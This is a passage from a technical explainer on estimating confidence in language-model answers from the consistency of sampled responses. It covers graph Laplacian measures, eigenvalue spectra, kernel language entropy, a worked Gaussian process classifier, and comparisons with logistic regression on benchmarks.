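Graph measures use the similarities between answers directly, without the yes-or-no decision on every pair that hard clusters require. Each answer is a point, and the link between answers *i* and *j* has a weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> based on their similarity. When the similarity comes from an entailment model, Lin and colleagues average the scores for the two directions. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps them separate, on the ground that the direction is itself informative.

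The simplest graph measure is the degree of an answer, the sum of its similarities to all *n* answers including itself:

*d*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>.

Lin and colleagues use *d*<sub>i</sub>/*n* as the confidence in answer *i*. If similarity is 1 for pairs that agree and 0 for pairs that don't, this is the share of answers that agree with answer *i*, which is 0.60 for a Paris answer and 0.20 for Lyon. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.3 instead, the values become 0.68 and 0.44. Paris still ranks first, but the gap narrows from 0.40 to 0.24. One minus the average of these values measures the uncertainty of the whole set.

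A second measure estimates the number of meanings without sorting the answers into clusters. It starts from the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the weights and degrees:

*L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>*WD*<sup>−1/2</sup>

Here *W* holds the weights, *D* has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *I* is the identity matrix. If every weight is 0 or 1, the number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of separate groups of answers. Lin and colleagues make this count continuous by summing max(0, 1 − *λ*<sub>k</sub>) over the eigenvalues *λ*<sub>k</sub>. In the French example, the sum is 3 when similarities are 1 within clusters and 0 between them. It falls to 1.79 when they are 0.9 and 0.3, because the weak links between clusters make them look partly merged.

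The eigenvectors of *L* also give each answer coordinates. An answer's eccentricity is its distance from the average position. With perfect similarities, this distance is 0.37 for each Paris answer and 0.89 for Lyon and Marseille. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares these measures with an even simpler one, LUQ, which averages the entailment probabilities over all pairs.

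Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object to semantic entropy because it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their alternative spreads similarity through the graph, much as heat spreads through a network. It uses the simpler Laplacian *L* = *D* − *W* and computes

*K* = e<sup>−*tL*</sup>,

where *t* sets how far the heat spreads. After rescaling *K* so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, the method takes their entropy, −Σ *λ*<sub>k</sub> ln *λ*<sub>k</sub>, which physicists call the von Neumann entropy.

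Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case by building a matrix with one block per cluster. For a cluster of *c* answers with total probability *p*, every entry in the block is *p*/*c*. That block has a single nonzero eigenvalue, *p*, so the von Neumann entropy of the matrix equals the semantic entropy.

The extra flexibility requires choosing a value for *t*. For the French example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.54 at *t* = 0.3, 1.02 at *t* = 1 and 0.12 at *t* = 3. At large *t*, the heat has spread evenly, so the answers look unanimous. Nikitin and colleagues warn about this collapse and suggest testing the measure on artificial graphs with more and more links to find unsuitable values of *t* without labelled data.

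Whether related answers should count as partial agreement is also debatable. In Nikitin and colleagues' example, a model asked which scientists contributed to probability theory answers "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", and both are right. But when a question has only one right answer, such as a year, closely related answers like "1904" and "1906" can't both be right.

### The eigenvalue spectrum

Hoche and colleagues sort the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix from largest to smallest and pass all of them to their Gaussian process classifier. A vector *v* is an eigenvector of a matrix *S*, with eigenvalue *λ*, if multiplying it by *S* only rescales it: *Sv* = *λv*. A matrix for *n* answers has *n* eigenvalues, so 20 answers give 20 features.

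Eigenvalues are used because they equal the cluster sizes when the encoder is perfect, that is, when it gives two answers a similarity of 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. This can be proved in four steps.

1. The matrix *S* has a 1 wherever two answers belong to the same cluster and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Take a cluster of *c* answers and let *v* have a 1 for each member and a 0 for every other answer. In the row of *S* for a member, the ones fall exactly on the *c* members, so multiplying the row by *v* gives *c*. In the row for any other answer, the ones all fall outside the cluster, and the result is 0. Therefore *Sv* = *cv*, and *c* is an eigenvalue. For the Paris cluster, *S* turns (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) into (3, 3, 3, 0, 0).
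3. The vectors for different clusters have no ones in the same place, so they are at right angles and each cluster contributes an eigenvalue of its own. Together these add up to *n*, the number of answers.
4. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is *n* ones. None of them can be negative, because *S* is a table of dot products. The cluster sizes already account for the full *n*, so all the other eigenvalues are 0.

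Hoche and colleagues prove the same result by showing that *S* shares its nonzero eigenvalues with a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes. For the French example, the ideal eigenvalues are 3, 1, 1, 0, 0.

With similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the eigenvalues become 3.10, 1.00, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10. They still sum to 5, but the pattern is less clear. The two values of 0.10 appear because the Paris answers are not quite identical (1 − 0.9), and the 0.70 appears because Lyon and Marseille are not quite unrelated (1 − 0.3). Dividing the eigenvalues by 5 and taking their entropy gives 1.05 nats. The ideal eigenvalues give 0.95 nats, the same as semantic entropy.

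### How far a real encoder departs from the ideal

Hoche and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage an imperfect encoder can do. If no similarity is wrong by more than *ε*, no eigenvalue is wrong by more than

√(*n*(*n* − 1)) × *ε*.

The proof treats the real matrix as the ideal one plus a matrix of errors. By Weyl's inequality, a standard result on symmetric matrices, adding the errors moves each eigenvalue by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error matrix. This value is at most the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The diagonal has no errors, and each of the other *n*(*n* − 1) entries is off by at most *ε*, which gives the bound. In the French example, *ε* is 0.3 and the bound is 1.34, while the largest actual error in an eigenvalue is 0.30.

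Hoche and colleagues ran a pilot study of how the eigenvalues behave with real encoders. For each of 100 questions about images, a language model wrote ten paraphrases of the right answer and five of an answer with a different meaning. The ideal eigenvalues are therefore 10 and 5, followed by 13 zeros. They compared a small external encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with the model's own hidden states. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

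| Source of the vectors | Largest eigenvalue | Second largest | *ε* | Sum of the other 13 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect encoder | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| External encoder | 8.41 | 3.96 | 0.49 | 2.63 | 7.1 |
| Hidden states | 11.73 | 1.85 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 9.7 |

The external encoder preserves the two-to-one pattern reasonably well, but it loses some of each cluster to the small eigenvalues because it treats paraphrases as slightly different. The hidden states make the two meanings look alike, so a 10–5 split resembles 12–2, even in the layer the researchers picked because it best approximated the ideal matrix.

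The bound guarantees very little here. For the external encoder it permits an error of about 7, so a largest eigenvalue that should be 10 could be anywhere from 2.9 to the maximum of 15. For the hidden states it rules out no possible value, since the largest eigenvalue is always at least 1. Guaranteeing every eigenvalue to within 1 when *n* is 20 would require every similarity to be accurate to within about 0.05.

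A better proof could not tighten the bound much, because errors of nearly this size can occur. Suppose 15 answers all have different meanings and the encoder gives every pair a similarity of 0.49. The largest eigenvalue should be 1, but it is 1 + 14 × 0.49 = 7.86. An encoder can make this kind of error if it rates answers as similar because they share a topic, as all answers to one question do. The argument for using the spectrum therefore depends on experiments rather than on the bound.

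It also depends on the classifier, which can learn what a blurred spectrum usually indicates without treating the eigenvalues as exact cluster sizes. This may be why the choice of encoder made little difference when Hoche and colleagues tried three general encoders with their classifier on VizWiz. AUROC was between 0.814 and 0.820, and ECE between 0.298 and 0.330. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi's trained encoder produced much larger gains, but for scores with no such classifier, so the gains may not fully carry over when one is used.

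### What each feature leaves out

The table gives the main features of the French example with perfect similarities and with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3. The clusters in the last column come from a threshold of 0.5.

| Feature | Perfect | 0.9 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meaning clusters | 3 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Continuous count of meanings | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| Degree of a Paris answer, divided by 5 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
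| Degree of the Lyon answer, divided by 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Eigenvalue spectrum | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3.10, 1.00, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Entropy of the spectrum | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Hard clustering groups answers whose similarity exceeds a threshold. With the right threshold, it cleanly separates answers that differ in meaning, but it discards how close each similarity was to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, similarities of 0.51 and 0.99 are treated the same.

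Any single number can be similar for quite different sets of answers. With ten answers, a 5–5 split has an entropy of 0.69 and an 8–1–1 split has 0.64, although the most common answer makes up 50% of the first set and 80% of the second. The spectrum distinguishes them, since its first values would ideally be 5 and 5 for the first set and 8, 1 and 1 for the second. This is the main argument for giving a classifier the whole spectrum instead of its entropy.

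Some summaries depend on the smallest eigenvalues, which are the less useful ones. Semantic volume, for example, adds up the logarithms of the eigenvalues, usually after a small correction to avoid zeros, so the smallest values affect it strongly. Without the correction, the semantic volume of the French example is −3.8. If the similarity among the Paris answers rises from 0.90 to 0.95, it drops to −5.2, although the answers still have the same three meanings. The same change lowers the entropy of the spectrum only from 1.05 to 0.98.

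Reordering the answers leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the spectrum does not identify which answer is being judged. Cluster counts and both kinds of entropy have the same limitation. Degree and eccentricity are computed for each answer, and Lin and colleagues found that they generally predicted the correctness of individual answers better than measures of the whole set. Li and colleagues give their classifier the full table of similarities and each answer's cluster, with clusters numbered from largest to smallest.

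One classifier can use both kinds of features. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy, the Laplacian measures and kernel language entropy can all use the same entailment matrix. Once the answers have been compared to build that matrix, the additional features take almost no further computation.

None of these features includes the text of the answers. Li and colleagues leave it out to help their classifier work on questions from other fields. A classifier trained on the text might learn that answers about French cities are usually true, which does not help with questions about medicine. A 3–1–1 split produces the same features in both fields, though the chance that the leading answer is true may differ. Without the text, however, the classifier cannot detect a notoriously difficult topic or distinguish five refusals from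 five confident answers.

The wording still affects the features indirectly, through the similarities. If a model writes long answers on one task and single words on another, an encoder may give different similarities to answers that agree equally well. The number of samples has to stay the same too. A classifier trained on the 20 eigenvalues of 20 answers cannot take a list of ten, and padding the list with zeros would make ten unanimous answers look like a cluster of only 10 out of 20.

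## Fitting a Gaussian process classifier

A classifier uses the features and labels of the training questions to learn how the chance of a true answer varies with the features. One way to do this is to choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers and tune them to fit the labels. A Gaussian process classifier instead starts with a probability distribution over smooth functions, gives more weight to the functions that fit the labels, and averages their predictions.

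Two training questions are enough to show every step. Each has one consistency feature, measured on an open-ended scale where higher values mean more agreement among the sampled answers. The first question has a feature value of 0.9 and the label true, and the second has a value of 0.4 and the label false.

### A distribution over functions

The functions do not produce probabilities directly. Each gives a question with features *x* a score *f*(*x*), which can be any number, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

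*s*(*f*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>).

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The data include the true and false labels but not the scores, so *f* is called a latent function.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the scores at any set of inputs jointly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Two ingredients define it. The mean function gives the expected score at each input before any labels arrive, and it is usually zero everywhere. The kernel gives the covariance between the scores at two inputs, and so determines how much a label on one question affects the estimate for another. Most kernels depend only on the distance *r* between the two lists of features. The squared-exponential kernel, also called the RBF kernel, is

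*k*(*r*) = *σ*² exp(−*r*² / 2*ℓ*²).

The variance *σ*² controls how far scores stray from zero, and the length *ℓ* controls how quickly they change as the features change. The Matérn kernel has a third setting, *ν*, for smoothness. With *z* = √(2*ν*) *r*/*ℓ*, it is

*k*(*r*) = *σ*² × (2<sup>1−*ν*</sup> / Γ(*ν*)) × *z*<sup>*ν*</sup> *B*<sub>*ν*</sub>(*z*),

where Γ is the gamma function and *B*<sub>*ν*</sub> is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. At *ν* = 1.5 this reduces to

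*k*(*r*) = *σ*² (1 + √3 *r*/*ℓ*) exp(−√3 *r*/*ℓ*).

The Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel as *ν* grows, but at *ν* = 1.5 it allows rougher functions. Two scores a distance *ℓ* apart have a correlation of 0.48 under this Matérn kernel and 0.61 under the squared-exponential. At twice that distance, the correlation is about 0.14 under both.

The worked example uses the squared-exponential kernel with a variance of 4 and a length of 0.25. Before any labels are used, the score at each point has a standard deviation of 2, so about 95% of the functions give it a score between −4 and 4, or a probability between 0.02 and 0.98. The two training points are 0.5 apart, so their scores have a covariance of 4e<sup>−2</sup> = 0.54. The matrix *K* of all variances and covariances has rows (4, 0.54) and (0.54, 4).

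### Why the posterior has no formula

Bayes' rule says how the labels change the distribution. The posterior, which is the distribution of the training scores once the labels are in, is proportional to the prior times the probability of the labels:

*p*(**f** | labels) ∝ *p*(labels | **f**) × *p*(**f**).

Here **f** is the list of scores at the training points. Each question labelled true contributes a factor of *s*(*f*<sub>i</sub>) to the probability of the labels, and each one labelled false contributes 1 − *s*(*f*<sub>i</sub>). In the example, we multiply the prior by *s*(*f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *s*(*f*<sub>2</sub>)), which favours functions that are high at 0.9 and low at 0.4.

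The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that fitting the classifier is difficult because a Gaussian prior times a product of sigmoids is not Gaussian. Turning the result into a probability distribution requires dividing it by its integral over all the training scores. No formula exists for that integral, which has 1,000 dimensions if there are 1,000 training questions. The problem does not arise when a Gaussian process predicts a measured quantity with Gaussian noise, because a Gaussian times a Gaussian is still Gaussian.

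### The Laplace approximation

The usual remedy, called the Laplace approximation, is to replace the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Williams and Barber (1998) used it to integrate over the scores in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*. Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) gives algorithms for it, and scikit-learn's *GaussianProcessClassifier*, a widely used free implementation, follows those algorithms. The method has four steps.

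1. Take the logarithm of the posterior. Apart from a constant, it is

   *L*(**f**) = Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *f*<sub>i</sub>) − ½ **f**<sup>T</sup>*K*<sup>−1</sup>**f**,

   where *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for true and 0 for false. The first term is larger for scores that fit the labels, and the second penalizes scores that the prior makes improbable.

2. Find the scores that make *L* largest. At the peak the slope is zero, which requires **f̂** = *K*(**y** − *s*(**f̂**)). In the example the two points mirror each other, so the scores are *a* and −*a*, and the condition becomes *a* = (4 − 0.54)(1 − *s*(*a*)). The solution is *a* = 0.96. A computer finds it by Newton's method, which fits a parabola to *L* at the current guess and jumps to the top of the parabola. Starting from 0, the first jump reaches 0.93 and the second 0.96. Since *L* has only one peak, the search cannot settle on a wrong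 one.

3. Measure the curvature at the peak, which is *K*<sup>−1</sup> + *W*. The matrix *W* has *s*(*f̂*<sub>i</sub>)(1 − *s*(*f̂*<sub>i</sub>)) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both diagonal entries in the example are 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20.

4. Use a Gaussian with mean **f̂** and covariance (*K*<sup>−1</sup> + *W*)<sup>−1</sup>. A sharper peak gives a narrower Gaussian. Each score in the example now has a variance of 2.21, down from 4, and a standard deviation of 1.49, down from 2.

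A single true-or-false label thus removes less than half of the prior variance of the score at its own point.

### From scores to a probability

A new question needs a score of its own. Let **k**<sub>*</sub> be the list of covariances between its score and the training scores. Under the approximation, the new score is Gaussian too, with mean and variance

*μ* = **k**<sub>*</sub><sup>T</sup>(**y** − *s*(**f̂**))

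*τ*² = *k*(0) − **k**<sub>*</sub><sup>T</sup>(*K* + *W*<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>**k**<sub>*</sub>.

The mean sums the residuals at the training points, weighting each by how closely its point is related to the new one. *Contextual Bayesian optimization with binary outputs* (2021) notes that once the new score has a Gaussian distribution, computing the probability only requires averaging over that one score.

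It would be simpler to put the mean score into the sigmoid. At a feature of 0.9 that gives the plug-in probability, *s*(0.96) = 0.72. But the score could well be 2.4 or −0.5, each one standard deviation from the mean, and these correspond to probabilities of 0.92 and 0.37. The sigmoid flattens out towards 1, so high scores add less to the average than low scores take away. The classifier therefore averages *s*(*f*) over the whole Gaussian. No exact formula exists for this average either, but a good approximation comes from replacing the sigmoid with a rescaled normal distribution curve, for which there is one:

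*p* ≈ *s*(*μ* / √(1 + π*τ*²/8)).

With *μ* = 0.96 and *τ*² = 2.21, the formula gives *s*(0.70) = 0.67, and direct numerical integration gives 0.665. The table applies the formula at five feature values.

| Feature | Mean score | Standard deviation of score | Plug-in probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (labelled false) | −0.96 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 (halfway) | 0.00 | 1.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
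| 0.90 (labelled true) | 0.96 | 1.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 1.20 | 0.53 | 1.89 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 2.00 (far from both) | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The estimate is 0.5 halfway between the training questions because the true and false labels cancel out. It is also 0.5 at 2.00, where neither label has any influence and the score has its prior mean of 0 and prior standard deviation of 2.

The Laplace approximation adds a small error. With only two labels, brute-force integration over the exact posterior is feasible, and it gives 0.68 at a feature of 0.9, compared with 0.665 from the Laplace approximation. A true label makes low scores improbable but hardly limits high ones, so the exact posterior has a long upper tail and its mean lies above its peak. A Gaussian centred on the peak misses this skew, which makes the estimate slightly too cautious. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples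 from the posterior, avoids the Gaussian assumption but takes much more computation. *Gaussian Process Classification*, an online text, mentions it as the other main way to compute the integrals.

### Few labels, base rates and cost

The averaged probability of 0.67 is lower than the plug-in probability of 0.72 because the classifier was trained on little data, and the gap shrinks as labels accumulate. If 100 training questions all had a feature of 0.9 and 70 of the answers were true, the standard deviation of the score would fall from 1.49 to 0.22, and both probabilities would be 0.70. This adjustment for limited data is one reason to use a Gaussian process when only a few hundred labels are available.

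A more cautious prediction is always closer to 0.5, which is sensible only if about half of the answers are true. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are true, and nine of the ten training questions with a certain feature value are labelled true. A classifier with the kernel variance of 4 then returns 0.83, although the base rate and the share of true labels are both 0.90. For a question unlike any in the training set, it returns 0.50. Hoche and colleagues justify the zero mean by saying that neither label is considered more probable in advance, but one label is usually more common in the training data. Setting the prior mean to the score that corresponds to the base rate corrects this. For a base rate of 0.9, that score is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. scikit-learn assumes a prior mean of zero, but its users can get a similar effect by adding a constant to the kernel, so that the overall level is fitted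 to the data.

The classifier also does not assume that more agreement makes an answer more likely to be true. In the example, the estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.59 as the feature rises from 0.9 to 1.2, because 1.2 is further from the training data, although a person would expect the estimate to rise or stay level. This flexibility helps if the true relation rises in some places and falls in others, but if it always rises, the classifier has to learn that from labels in every region where it will be used.

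The computation needed for fitting is a further limit. *Faster variational inducing input Gaussian process classification* (2016) notes that it grows with the cube of the number of training questions, because fitting requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each question. Going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation. The matrix for 10,000 questions has 100 million entries and fills 0.8 gigabytes at the usual precision, and the program has to repeat the inversion at each Newton step. Methods with inducing inputs reduce the computation by summarizing the training set in fewer points. For a consistency-based classifier, the simplest way to reduce it is to train on fewer questions, since the first few hundred provide most of the classifier's ability to tell true answers from false ones.

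### Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty

Hoche and colleagues call their method Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty, or SGPU. It uses the 20 eigenvalues as features, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the encoder, and one majority-vote label per question. The kernel is a Matérn with *ν* = 1.5 and a length scale of 1, the scikit-learn defaults.

They tested it on eight datasets. Four consist of questions about images. OKVQA requires outside knowledge, VQARAD uses medical scans, ADVQA has questions written to mislead models, and VizWiz uses photographs taken by blind people. In CIFAR10 and Imagenette, the model has to name what an image shows, with ten possible classes in each. TriviaQA and PopQA are text only. Four models answered the questions about images (Qwen2.5-VL with three and seven billion parameters, llava-mistral-7b and idefics2-8b), and Llama-3.1-8B answered the text questions. The training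 sets had 2,000 to 10,000 questions, and the test sets had 500 to 5,000.

The eight baselines are scores computed without labels:

- predictive entropy, based on the probabilities of the answers
- semantic entropy, both with answer probabilities and with simple counts
- kernel language entropy, with two different graph kernels
- two versions of semantic volume computed from the model's hidden states, called Cos Eigenscore and Cov Eigenscore
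- UMPIRE, which combines semantic volume with answer probabilities.

The table compares SGPU's AUROC with that of the best baseline on each dataset. The figures for the six image datasets are averages over the four models.

| Dataset | SGPU | Best baseline | Name of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.882 | 0.841 | Cos Eigenscore |
| Imagenette | 0.749 | 0.769 | Cov Eigenscore |
| OKVQA | 0.788 | 0.768 | UMPIRE |
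| VQARAD | 0.752 | 0.724 | UMPIRE |
| ADVQA | 0.711 | 0.700 | Kernel language entropy |
| VizWiz | 0.828 | 0.798 | UMPIRE |
| TriviaQA | 0.870 | 0.860 | Kernel language entropy |
| PopQA | 0.908 | 0.871 | UMPIRE |

SGPU scores highest on seven of the eight datasets, with an average lead of 0.02 over the best baseline for each dataset. This is a strict comparison, because nobody knows in advance which baseline will do best. Averaged over the eight datasets, SGPU scores 0.811 and UMPIRE, the best single baseline, scores 0.763. SGPU also needs only the text of the answers, whereas UMPIRE and both Eigenscores need the model's internal states.

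Some of SGPU's leads are small. With 1,000 test questions, an AUROC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.01, which is as large as SGPU's lead on TriviaQA, although testing both methods on the same questions cancels part of that error. SGPU also loses to some baselines on particular models, which is not visible in the averages. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OKVQA, its AUROC of 0.730 was lower than that of five of the eight baselines. For idefics2-8b, Cov Eigenscore had an average AUROC of 0.765 over the six image datasets, compared with 0.746 for SGPU.

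Imagenette is unusual because no baseline except Cov Eigenscore scored above 0.625, so agreement between answers was a poor guide to truth there. Cov Eigenscore uses the covariance of the hidden states, while Cos Eigenscore uses the cosines of the angles between them, which discard the lengths of the vectors. Cov Eigenscore scored 0.769 and Cos Eigenscore scored 0.625, so the lengths may carry information about correctness that comparing meanings can't supply. SGPU's score of 0.749 is surprisingly high for a method based on cosines. This may be because, with only ten classes, answers that name the same class tend to produce similar small eigenvalues. The classifier could then learn which classes the model often gets wrong, which would be useless on other images.

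SGPU trains on thousands of labels and the baselines use none, so the comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the Gaussian process. Any classifier trained on the same eigenvalues and labels might do as well.

### The choice of kernel

Hoche and colleagues tried 14 kernel settings on VizWiz with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used Matérn kernels with *ν* of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, squared-exponential kernels with lengths from 0.5 to 2.5, and rational quadratic kernels, which behave like a mixture of squared-exponential kernels with different lengths. AUROC was always between 0.810 and 0.819, and they concluded that the kernel needs no tuning.

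The results are similar even though the settings differ a good deal in how far they spread information between questions. Suppose the encoder is perfect and the eigenvalues go into the kernel unscaled. A question whose 20 answers split 12–8 is then √8 = 2.83 away from one whose answers split 10–10. Under a squared-exponential kernel, their scores are practically independent at a length scale of 0.5 but have a correlation of 0.53 at a length scale of 2.5. The results can still be similar because VizWiz has 10,000 training questions, so nearly every test question has close labelled neighbours, and it matters little whether more distant questions also contribute. The choice of setting could matter more with 200 training questions, which the 14 settings do not test.

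It is also unclear whether the lengths stayed at the listed values. By default, scikit-learn treats a kernel's settings as starting points and adjusts them to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all functions in the prior. If this adjustment was on, the four squared-exponential kernels would normally have ended up with the same length and AUROC. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.812 to 0.819, so either the adjustment was off or it stopped at different lengths.

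The marginal likelihood is a poor guide to the kernel's settings when there are few labels. In the two-question example it is 0.24. Shrinking the length until the two scores are independent raises it to 0.25, because the labels differ and a longer length makes differing labels less likely. Maximising the marginal likelihood would therefore select a classifier that learns nothing about one question from another. Williams and Barber dealt with uncertainty about the settings by averaging over them as well as over the scores, while scikit-learn picks a single best value for each setting.

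The kernel's variance also affects the predicted probabilities. scikit-learn's Matérn kernel has a variance of 1 unless the user multiplies it by a constant, and Hoche and colleagues don't list one. With a variance of 1, about 95% of the prior functions give any one question a probability between 0.12 and 0.88. Many similar training questions can move the estimate outside this range, but a rare pattern of answers will get a probability close to 0.5 even if the few examples of it all have the same label.

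### Flagging doubtful predictions

The spread of the scores also indicates how well the training data support each estimate. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 because the training data contain 1,000 similar questions, half with true answers. More labels would not help, because the features do not separate the true answers from the false ones. But more labels could move the estimate far from 0.5 if the training data contain no similar questions.

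Hoche and colleagues use this spread to flag a prediction as unsafe if its probability is within half a standard deviation of 0.5. On VizWiz with llava-mistral-7b, removing the flagged predictions raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853. They take this as confirmation that the rule finds unreliable predictions.

The rule's effect depends on which standard deviation it uses, and there are at least three candidates. The natural choice is the standard deviation of *s*(*f*) as the score *f* varies, which describes uncertainty about the probability itself. Another is the standard deviation of the true-or-false outcome, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and a third is that of the score, which is on a different scale from the probability. The table applies the rule with each of them to the worked example at a feature of 0.9, where *p* is 0.67.

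| Standard deviation of | Value | Range | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the probability *s*(*f*) | 0.25 | 0.54 to 0.79 | no |
| the outcome | 0.47 | 0.43 to 0.90 | yes |
| the score *f* | 1.49 | −0.08 to 1.41 | yes |

The outcome's standard deviation depends only on *p*, so a rule based on it would flag every probability between 0.28 and 0.72 and add no information about the classifier's uncertainty. The score's standard deviation can give a range that extends below 0 or above 1, as it does here. Hoche and colleagues refer to the "predictive standard deviation" without giving a formula, and readers can't infer one from the software. Scikit-learn returns class probabilities and, since version 1.7, the mean and variance of the score, but no standard deviation for the probability. Users have to compute that from the mean and variance, for example by drawing many scores from the Gaussian, passing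 each through the sigmoid and taking the standard deviation of the results.

Even with the natural choice, the rule mixes two kinds of uncertainty. It always flags a probability of exactly 0.5, however many training questions support it, and with plenty of data it flags almost only probabilities close to 0.5. For 100 questions with the same feature, 70 of them true, the standard deviation of the probability is 0.05, and with that standard deviation the rule would flag only probabilities within 0.025 of 0.5.

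This affects how to read the rise in AUROC, because removing predictions close to 0.5 raises AUROC even without using the standard deviation to choose them. If a classifier's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, its AUROC is 0.833. Removing the 15% of predictions closest to 0.5 raises that to 0.858, a gain of 0.025, which is the same as Hoche and colleagues report.

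The paper does not report how many of the 2,000 test predictions the rule removed. The gain would be impressive if the rule removed 5% of them, but at 30% it could be worse than discarding the predictions with probabilities nearest to 0.5. A fair test would remove the same number of predictions with each method and compare the AUROC on the remaining predictions.

The standard deviation also doesn't reflect errors in the labels or changes in the setting. It shrinks as similar training questions accumulate, even if a judge mislabelled many of them. It also depends on the kernel, since a longer length scale makes more training questions count as similar. If a different language model produces patterns of agreement like those in the training data, the standard deviation stays small even when that model's answers are true much less often.

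## Logistic regression, graph networks and other classifiers

The Gaussian process turns consistency features into a probability, but any classifier that outputs probabilities can replace it. Researchers have also used logistic regression, graph networks, tree ensembles and weighted averages. In 2024, Pedapati and colleagues and Li and colleagues each used a learned predictor to estimate confidence from several generated answers. More than a year later, Hoche and colleagues described their Gaussian process approach as, to their knowledge, the first to do this. Their claim may still hold if it refers only to Gaussian processes.

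### Logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through the sigmoid function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>m</sub>*x*<sub>m</sub>)</sup>).

Fitting finds the weights and the constant *b* that make the training labels most probable. Raising feature *x*<sub>k</sub> by one multiplies the odds that the answer is true, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e<sup>*w*<sub>k</sub></sup>, so each weight can be interpreted directly.

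Suppose the features are the number of meaning clusters, with a weight of −0.8, and the average word overlap, with a weight of 3, and that *b* is 1. The five answers about the capital of France form three clusters and have an average overlap of 0.23. The weighted sum is 1 − 2.4 + 0.69 = −0.71, which gives a probability of 0.33. If the model had written all five as "The capital of France is …", the overlap would be 0.88 and the probability 0.78, although the answers would still form clusters of three, one and one. The classifier can't correct for the effect of this shared wording unless another feature distinguishes it from agreement in meaning.

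The formula also limits the patterns that logistic regression can fit. Suppose the features are the ideal eigenvalues of 20 answers, and that 90% of answers are true when all 20 agree and 30% are true when they split 10–10. The eigenvalues for a 15–5 split are halfway between those for the other two cases, so its total must be halfway too, which gives a probability of 0.66. If the actual probability is 0.45, no choice of weights fits all three cases. A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel can fit them, and so can logistic regression with an extra feature such as the entropy of the spectrum.

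Giving the weights in logistic regression a Gaussian prior turns it into a Gaussian process classifier whose kernel is based on the dot product of the features. A Matérn kernel instead lets the log-odds vary nonlinearly with the features, but it needs more labels and is much slower to fit on large training sets. With logistic regression, more agreement also always raises the estimated probability that the answer is true, provided the fitted weight on agreement is positive.

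### Pedapati and colleagues' classifier

Pedapati and colleagues used 11 features. Two of them, the number of meaning clusters and the average word overlap among the answers, are computed separately for the original prompt and each of the four altered ones, which gives ten features. The last feature applies to responses of two or more sentences. It is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the parts of a randomly split response contradict each other.

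They fitted a separate logistic regression for each dataset and language model, using 1,000 labelled examples. The table gives each regression's AUROC on question answering, with the best AUROC among seven untrained scores in brackets.

| Dataset | Llama 2 | Flan-UL2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.88 (0.79) | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.96 (0.94) |
| SQuAD | 0.83 (0.74) | 0.80 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.70) | 0.91 (0.86) |
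| CoQA | 0.92 (0.78) | 0.87 (0.79) | 0.81 (0.79) | 0.95 (0.91) |
| Natural Questions | 0.85 (0.75) | 0.93 (0.86) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.93 (0.90) |

The average lead is 0.07, but for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, it is only about 0.035.

The classifier did much worse on summarization. On two sets of news articles, its AUROC was 0.77 and 0.73 for the model Pegasus, and 0.57 on both for BART. Word overlap alone did slightly better for BART, at 0.60 and 0.59, even though it was one of the classifier's features. Fitting maximizes the probability of the labels rather than the quality of the ranking, so a classifier can rank answers worse than one of its features does. Summaries can also differ without being wrong, which makes agreement weaker evidence of truth.

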